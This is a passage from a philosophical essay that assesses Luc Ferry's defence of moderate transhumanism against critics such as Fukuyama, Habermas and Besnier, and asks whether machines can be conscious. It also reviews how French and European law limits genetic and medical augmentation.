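Cicero is harder to dismiss than Ferry suggests, because the speaker in his dialogue, Cato the Elder, boasts in his eighties of having taken up Greek literature as an old man. Rousseau also supports Ferry's case less well than Ferry suggests. Oliveira points out that perfectibility in the *Discourse* produces moral decline as well as progress, which makes Rousseau a poor fit for an optimistic history of improvement. Just after the lines about imbecility, Rousseau wonders whether this almost unlimited faculty is the source of all human misfortunes.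 A supporter of longer youth can accept that, but has to admit that it would also give people more time to get worse.

The argument from Rousseau also supports preserving faculties more clearly than it supports adding new ones. Someone who loses her memory at 85 is losing what she acquired, and she can want to prevent that without being interested in superhuman intelligence.

### Human nature and human rights

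Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist, objects to Rousseau's idea itself. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that human nature exists, that it consists of the typical characteristics human beings owe to their genes, and that, together with religion, it defines our most basic values. He believes all people share an essential human quality beneath their differences of skin color, talent or beauty. He calls this quality Factor X and bases every person's claim to equal respect on it. Factor X is a combination of traits, so he does not equate it with reason or any other single trait. He argues that biotechnology could break up this combination and so destroy the basis of equal rights.

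Le Dévédec shows that Fukuyama's position directly opposes a humanism like Ferry's. Fukuyama blames Rousseau's idea of perfectibility for preparing the way for Immanuel Kant to separate morality from nature, and he wants philosophy to return to the pre-Kantian tradition of basing rights on nature. Ferry starts from perfectibility and denies that nature can be the basis of rights or morality.

By Vilaça's account, Ferry does not think Fukuyama's case against transhumanism is the best one, and only touches on the weaknesses Vilaça finds in it, namely its Christian assumptions and exaggerated fear. Hottois, quoted by Le Dévédec, makes the more precise criticism that Fukuyama treats human nature as something technology can alter when he warns of danger, but as a fixed essence when he wants it to justify liberal democracy. If our nature is a collection of genetic facts that might have been different,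 it can't make any political system necessary.

People already hold equal rights despite very unequal abilities, which suggests that rights have never depended on biological similarity. Ferry's praise of the laws that protect disabled people supports the same conclusion. This answers Fukuyama's theory, but a political danger remains. A group of people who lived twice as long as their neighbours and thought much faster might stop respecting their neighbours' rights, whatever the philosophical basis of those rights.

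### Marriage for love and the edited child

On autonomy Ferry speaks most plainly for himself:

1. Democratic progress has meant replacing what families, villages and custom impose on people with what they freely choose.
2. Genes and ageing are still imposed on us from outside.
3. Augmentation would bring them under human choice.
4. So augmentation belongs to the same democratic movement, though laws must regulate it as they do any freedom.

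Ferry's model is marriage for love, in which couples choose each other rather than accept a match made by their parents or village. He keeps his approval of this wider choice separate from his distrust of the technology giants that pay for much of the research. In 2016 he also admitted to a certain vertigo, because people who used to let God, custom or nature define what they are would increasingly have to define it themselves.

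Ferry's comparison with marriage works well for an adult who wants a better heart, but it counts against his case when applied to embryos. When parents choose a child's genes, the child has to live with a choice the parents made, just as people once had to live with marriages their families arranged.

This is close to the objection the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). Children can argue with their upbringing and reject it, but they can't argue with an intention their parents have built into their bodies. Habermas thinks a child designed this way might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her own life. Her relationship with her parents would also be unequal, because they designed her and she could never design them. He thinks democracy depends on people recognising each other as free and equal by birth.

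Habermas allows embryo editing to prevent serious disease, since we can reasonably assume that the future person would agree to it. The line between treatment and augmentation then has a moral purpose, which is to show where parents can safely presume consent. The transhumanists' example of the two short men does not undermine that purpose. But the consent test doesn't match this line exactly. Almost anyone would consent to being resistant to cancer, and it is hard to see why parents could presume consent to a cure but not to a safe form of protection that no human being has yet had.

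Ferry replies by asking whether parents who refuse the benefits of science for moral or religious reasons might one day face their children's reproaches, a question Assis quotes as a difficulty for Habermas. Once a technology is available, leaving a child's genes alone is also a choice. This argument is strong for disease, on which Habermas already agrees, and for protection against disease, but much weaker for particular talents. A son could also reproach his parents for giving him an athlete's body if it made other things he might have wanted harder to achieve.

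In *Equívocos da Crítica Habermasiana à Eugenia Liberal*, Felipe (2005) also replies to Habermas that people have always had children for purposes of their own, such as saving a marriage or providing an heir. But an heir can refuse to run the family business, and the question for Habermas is whether she could refuse her genes in the same way.

Ferry's philosophy suggests that she could. Communauté Saint-Martin's *L'homme du futur* (2020) quotes him identifying with a "second humanism", on which human beings, unlike animals, are not prisoners of a natural programme. If we aren't prisoners of a natural programme, it is unclear why we would be prisoners of one that our parents had edited. But Ferry can't rely on this too heavily, because his argument from justice assumes that inheriting bad genes matters a great deal, and it matters less the freer we are of our genes. He could say that genes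 determine much about people's health but little about what they do with it. Parents would then have good reasons for choosing their child's health and rather poor ones for trying to choose the child's character.

Vilaça counts four objections to Habermas in Ferry's second chapter and finds them pertinent. But none of these objections removes the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for somebody else, and the argument from autonomy is convincing only when people choose for themselves.

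### Changing people or changing society

Habermas has also complained that American philosophers discuss how to share out augmentation fairly without first asking whether it is desirable. Le Dévédec, who quotes this with approval, is not a bioconservative. He accuses Fukuyama and Leon Kass, who chaired the American council that produced *Beyond Therapy*, of abandoning the modern idea that human beings make their own political order, and he criticizes the transhumanists for the same reason.

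Le Dévédec made his objection in a 2016 article in Le Figaro, which the bioethics news site Gènéthique summarised. He argues that Enlightenment thinkers wanted to improve society by political means, whereas transhumanists want to change human beings to fit the existing society. He calls this "the most perfect form of depoliticisation". He thinks the social effects are already visible in growing intolerance of disability and a cult of youth that treats old age as a disease to cure at all costs. Safe technologies and fair access would not answer his objection, because people would still have stopped questioning the conditions they were adapting to.

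Ferry replies in the heading of his third idea, where he writes of *completing* the fight against social inequality with a fight against natural inequality. A country can reform its schools and edit genes at the same time. Ferry could also dispute Le Dévédec's history. He traces moderate transhumanism to a humanism that runs from Pico della Mirandola in the Renaissance to the Marquis de Condorcet. Writing during the French Revolution, Condorcet hoped both for greater equality and for medicine that would lengthen life with no limit we could set in advance.

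Who is right seems to depend on the condition. No political reform would cure Huntington's disease, and it would be cruel to tell a patient to wait for a better society. But the two short men suffer, as Ferry himself puts it, in a society that values tall people more. Making short people taller would relieve some of them but leave the prejudice intact, and whoever was shortest afterwards would face it instead. Medical treatment and social reform may also compete for the same money and attention.

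### Risk

Ferry begins his chapter on the critics by saying that the most serious objections to transhumanism often come from common sense and are not always the most sophisticated. The obvious one is that augmentation might be dangerous. He answers that if we always followed the precautionary principle, nobody would still be selling aspirin.

Vilaça, who otherwise recommends the book as an introduction, finds this disappointing. Every medical advance carries risks, so appealing to common sense adds nothing that supporters of augmentation, such as Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, have not already discussed. The harder task is to decide whether the reasons for permitting or forbidding augmentation are stronger, and Vilaça thinks Ferry leaves this undone when he concludes that the debate is far from over. The 2023 article partly meets this complaint, because Ferry endorses reasons for allowing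 augmentation in it.

The aspirin example supports augmentation less than Ferry supposes. Someone with a fever accepts a small risk of bleeding in exchange for relief. A healthy person has no illness to relieve, so the same drug can be unreasonable to take for improvement even if it is reasonable as a treatment.

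## Where Ferry sets the limit: augmented humans, posthumans and regulation

Ferry does not want to restrict medicine to therapy, so he needs a different limit. In the introduction to *La revolución transhumanista*, he writes that the discussion always comes back to whether we want to make human beings more human, and therefore better, or to dehumanise them by artificially creating a new species, the posthumans. On this view, an implant or an edited gene may be acceptable as long as the recipient remains human.

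### Condorcet and Kurzweil

Ferry uses this question to divide transhumanists into two camps. The first wants only to improve the human species, strengthening its humanity without giving it up. The second wants to manufacture posthumans, possibly merged with machines, with bodies and intelligence infinitely superior to ours. He thinks the first camp continues the humanist tradition of Condorcet, while the second knowingly breaks with humanism in all its forms.

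In the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, written in hiding in 1793 and 1794, Condorcet imagined a time when people would die only from extraordinary accidents or an ever slower loss of vital force. He also wondered whether parents could pass on improved strength and intelligence to their children, but he said that human beings would not become immortal. Ferry defended a similar programme in 2023, which also ruled out immortality. However, Condorcet set no limit to human improvement, which makes him a strange authority for Ferry, who is looking for one.

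Ferry's example of the second camp is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who joined Google in 2012. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast that by 2045 machine intelligence would far outstrip ours and people would merge with it. He also expected them eventually to move their minds onto other hardware. Kurzweil argues that a civilisation merged with its machines would still be human, because our species is the one that seeks to go beyond its limits. This is uncomfortably close to the perfectibility that Ferry takes from Rousseau, and Kurzweil would say that his programme would make people more human.

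### What "more human" measures

If "more human" is read biologically, Ferry's limit would be fairly easy to apply, because biologists can test, for example, whether two populations can have fertile children together. But nobody belongs to a species more or less than anyone else, and this test would allow almost anything. A woman with an eagle's eyesight and a computer in her skull could still have children with an ordinary man.

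On a second reading, "more human" refers to the capacities that distinguish us from animals, chiefly freedom and the ability to keep learning. This fits Ferry's use of Rousseau best, but Kurzweil can accept it too. If better functioning makes people more human, though, then blind people were less human before they received the retinal implant. Ferry praises the protection of disabled people, so he can't want to say that.

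"More human" can also be read morally, as something like "more humane". In 2023 Ferry hoped that longer lives would give humanity the chance to be less stupid, less uncultivated and less savage. That aim is attractive, but it is a poor rule for approving a treatment, because a regulator has to decide before anyone has lived the extra decades, and whether they make a person wiser depends on what he does with them.

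The question works better as a negative test, in which we ask only whether a technology would take away something a life needs to be human. The French philosopher Besnier (2023) suggests what that might be in *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain*, where he argues that abolishing birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death would abolish the human being, and that to reject posthumanism we would have to accept our vulnerability. Ferry's friend Comte-Sponville, who wrote the foreword, calls this a humanism of finitude.

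Vulnerability is a matter of degree, and every vaccine reduces it, so Besnier can hardly object to every reduction. But people who all want to keep us human may use opposing standards for what counts as human. A healthy life of 150 years looks more human to someone who judges by perfectibility, but less human to someone who judges by finitude. Ferry's reading of Rousseau suggests that Ferry would choose perfectibility, which has no upper limit.

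### From one camp to the other

In 2023, Ferry treated transhumanism and posthumanism as separate projects, the first serious and the second a delusion. Besnier treats them more like stages. In Comte-Sponville's summary of his view, transhumanism begins with any augmentation of human beings, and posthumanism comes after we have crossed the limit of humanity. Besnier also uses "posthumanism" for a system of values meant to replace traditional humanism.

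He denies that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment. He argues that progress is continuous, whereas they are waiting for a mutation, such as the arrival of a self-aware artificial intelligence. This describes Kurzweil fairly, but it hardly fits a laboratory trying to delay heart disease. Besnier lists stem cells and mind uploading together as transhumanist hopes, which makes it easy to overlook people who want stem cells but not mind uploading.

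In *Differentiating Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, the Spanish philosophers García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025) make a distinction much like Ferry's. They use "human enhancement" for most of what he calls transhumanism, and keep "transhumanism" for the wish to transcend the species. In their account, supporters of enhancement want particular improvements and may reject one because it conflicts with another, while transhumanists want the "complete package". Supporters of enhancement also want to keep the biological body, which transhumanists see as inadequate hardware.

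For them, the size of an improvement does not decide whether someone who wants it is a transhumanist or a supporter of enhancement. A supporter of enhancement might favour a drastic change, and a transhumanist might be content with small steps towards a new species. But they think the two would usually stop at different points. A transhumanist would generally prefer 1,000 years of life to 200, whereas a supporter of enhancement might prefer 200, which is long enough to finish many projects that people now leave unfinished.

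This is clearer than asking what is "more human", because we can often find out what a movement aims at, but it is less useful for judging a device. The same brain implant could help a paralysed patient, a healthy man who wants to type faster and an engineer who hopes to leave his body behind. An agency deciding whether to license the implant learns little from the engineer's hopes. People could also gradually become a new species without anyone intending it. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández leave open whether enhancement will lead to transhumanism, which they call an empirical problem that only time will resolve. Ferry concedes that his first camp can gradually turn into the second.

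The retinal implant shows why such a slide might be hard to notice. It already joins a person to a machine, and nobody thinks the patient is any less human for it, so the limit can't be hybridisation as such. Another possible limit is the maximum anyone has reached without new technology. According to García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman capacity as one that exceeds that maximum. By that standard, the 150 healthy years that Ferry hopes for are already posthuman. Ferry could reply that a woman of 150 who learns, loves and eventually dies is obviously human. That seems right, but it relies on our ability to recognise a human being, which doesn't help in disputed cases.

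Jean-François Mattei, a geneticist who was health minister in the same government as Ferry, thinks medicine went wrong earlier, when it stopped confining itself to repair. According to Gènéthique's *Jean François Mattei*, a report of one of his talks, he called the move to augmentation a clear fracture in medicine, whose mission had always been to treat. He traced the fracture to 1946, when the World Health Organization defined health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. In his view, this definition made doctors responsible for our happiness and encouraged a "betterism" of better sleep, better nutrition and better sex.

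Like Ferry, Mattei distinguishes the augmented person, who is still human, from the transformed one. He doubts that people will stop at augmentation, because they always want to go further. But if medicine changed its aim in 1946, it has pursued well-being for eighty years without producing any posthumans, so augmentation may not lead to transformation as readily as he fears. Gènéthique also quotes Mattei as saying that the danger lies in how people use a technique, not in the technique itself, which Ferry could accept. Mattei's remedy is a return to the dignity and sacredness of mankind. Ferry could accept the appeal to dignity but not the one to sacredness.

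### Conscious machines

Ferry does not think anyone can create the posthumans Kurzweil envisions, whether by uploading a consciousness onto a USB stick or by building an artificial brain with human emotions.

In 2023 he traces the hope to the philosophical materialism of those who hold it. They believe that we are already living, very complicated machines, and that mind and body are one thing, as the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza taught. They point out that if you destroy someone's brain, he will think much less well. They add that life and consciousness emerged from lifeless matter, so a sufficiently complex network of artificial neurons should one day produce consciousness too. Ferry calls the argument about the brain strong and stupid, and says he doesn't believe the conclusion for a second.

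He doesn't say what is wrong with the argument, but his objection may be that a broken radio plays badly even though the music comes from elsewhere. In the same way, the effects of brain damage don't prove materialism, though it could still be true.

Rejecting materialism wouldn't settle whether a machine could be conscious, so Ferry needs a further argument about machines. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers rejects materialism but still thinks that a silicon system organised exactly like a brain would be conscious. The American philosopher John Searle thought that brains cause consciousness by ordinary biological processes, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough to produce it.

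Ferry could make a simpler objection to uploading, whether or not he accepts materialism. Suppose a clinic scanned a woman's brain and ran a perfect copy on a computer while she was still alive. There would be two of them, and the copy's survival would be little comfort to her when she died.

In *IA* (2025) Ferry returned to conscious machines and immortality, but the publisher's summary leaves both questions open. According to the summary, most researchers expect within the next decade an artificial general intelligence able to surpass us in every field, but it lists consciousness as a separate question. In 2023 Ferry denied that machines could be conscious. The summary also mentions that Deep Blue, a machine "without a soul", beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A machine that beat people at everything might have no more inner life than Deep Blue did. Gains in capability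 therefore do not refute Ferry, nor could a machine's failures prove him right.

The question was still disputed in August 2026, when Hecht (2026), in *IA quelqu’un ?*, began an inquiry among scientists and philosophers. He starts with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who swore in 2022 that he had glimpsed a mind in the system he was working on and then lost his job. Hecht also recalls meeting Guy Paillet, the French co-inventor of a chip with hundreds of small electronic "neurons" that learned to recognise shapes. Researchers who dreamed of transferring minds were very interested in the chip, although it was nowhere near able to do that.

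If Ferry is right that Kurzweil's conscious machines are impossible, a limit that excludes only them would prevent nothing. The dangers Ferry described in 2016 would remain. Irreversible germline changes or crossing humans with animals could in principle produce a new species without any conscious computer. Since 2019 he has tied posthumanism to strong AI, which makes posthumanism easier to dismiss but leaves these biological routes out of its definition.

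### Between banning everything and allowing everything

Ferry's policy starts from two positions he considers untenable, the first of which is a total ban. In *La revolución transhumanista*, he asks readers to imagine that doctors could eliminate Alzheimer's disease, cystic fibrosis, Huntington's disease and some cancers by irreversibly changing the human genome. He thinks nobody could seriously refuse. Some religious authorities would object, but they also object to assisted reproduction, and that hardly stops even their own believers from using it.

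Ferry is probably right that no ban would survive such a cure. But everything on his list is a disease, so a country could allow all these treatments and still forbid augmentation, rather than banning or allowing everything. The thought experiment therefore doesn't rule out the old policy of limiting medicine to therapy, and Ferry has to rely on his other arguments to reject it.

Ferry argues against allowing everything by warning of real monsters, hybrids of human, machine and animal that would no longer have anything to do with humanity. He says the prospect provokes a reflex of terror in almost all of us. Yet in 2023, after describing how audiences react to the idea of genetically modified people, he complains that fear is fertile ground for conservative ideologies. He needs to explain why we should trust our terror of hybrids but not the fear of genetically modified people.

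That leaves regulation, which Ferry expects to be harder here than in any other field. The technologies develop at a frantic pace, and he cites Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every eighteen months. They are also hard to understand, since a specialist could spend a lifetime on any one of them and politicians have to judge them in combination. The companies behind them are gigantic. Besnier adds the difficulty that transhumanists are generally libertarians who regard the state as archaic.

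The argument that technology moves too fast to regulate is weaker for medicine than for software. Computer chips may improve every year, but a new implant still needs long clinical trials and regulatory approval before patients can receive it. Ferry illustrates government helplessness with the French ban on UberPop, an app for hiring unlicensed drivers, which he compares to stopping the Amazon with a tea strainer. But Uber suspended UberPop in France in July 2015 and did not bring it back, though it kept its business with licensed drivers.

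Ferry's proposals are general. He wants intelligent, finely adjusted limits, preferably international, and in 2023 he adds that the state should defend the common good against companies that escape political control. He does not list the procedures he would prohibit or say who would decide on new ones. Vilaça, who wants global rules before some of the techniques exist, admits that, "in consonance with Ferry", he has no regulatory proposal. Vilaça has little hope that states and international bodies will have the power, or even the interest, to restrain the companies.

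### Laws that rely on therapeutic purpose

Existing law is more specific, and much of it still depends on whether an intervention has a medical purpose. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. France ratified the treaty in 2011, and its Civil Code also bans altering people's genes in order to change their descendants.

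The first condition covers prevention as well as repair, so editing the CCR5 gene to protect a child from HIV might satisfy it, but would fail the second. Repairing a defective gene in an embryo would also fail the second condition, although Ferry says nobody could reasonably oppose it. He is more permissive here than French law. He and the treaty both accept treatment as a purpose, but the treaty forbids treatment that aims to change later generations, so the disagreement is not about augmentation.

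French law on assisted reproduction, which Ferry cited in 2016, used to require a medical purpose as well. Doctors could help only heterosexual couples who were infertile or risked passing on a serious disease. The bioethics law of August 2021 opened the procedure to female couples and single women and removed the infertility requirement. Many of the women who now qualify are healthy. Doctors who help them are neither repairing anything nor giving them a new capacity, so this kind of medicine doesn't obviously fit either of Ferry's two models.

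Cosmetic surgery is another exception. The Civil Code generally requires a medical necessity for any interference with the body, but France allows cosmetic operations under separate rules, which include a detailed estimate and a fifteen-day wait before surgery. The 2021 law also lets the government ban devices and techniques that alter brain activity, whatever their purpose, if it suspects a serious danger to health. This power is probably the closest French law comes to the kind of regulation Ferry wants.

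Parliament has to re-examine the 2021 law by August 2028, and the national ethics committee opened public consultations in early 2026. But France can't set the international limits Ferry asks for on its own. Germany and the United Kingdom never signed the Oviedo Convention, and neither the United States nor China is a party to it.
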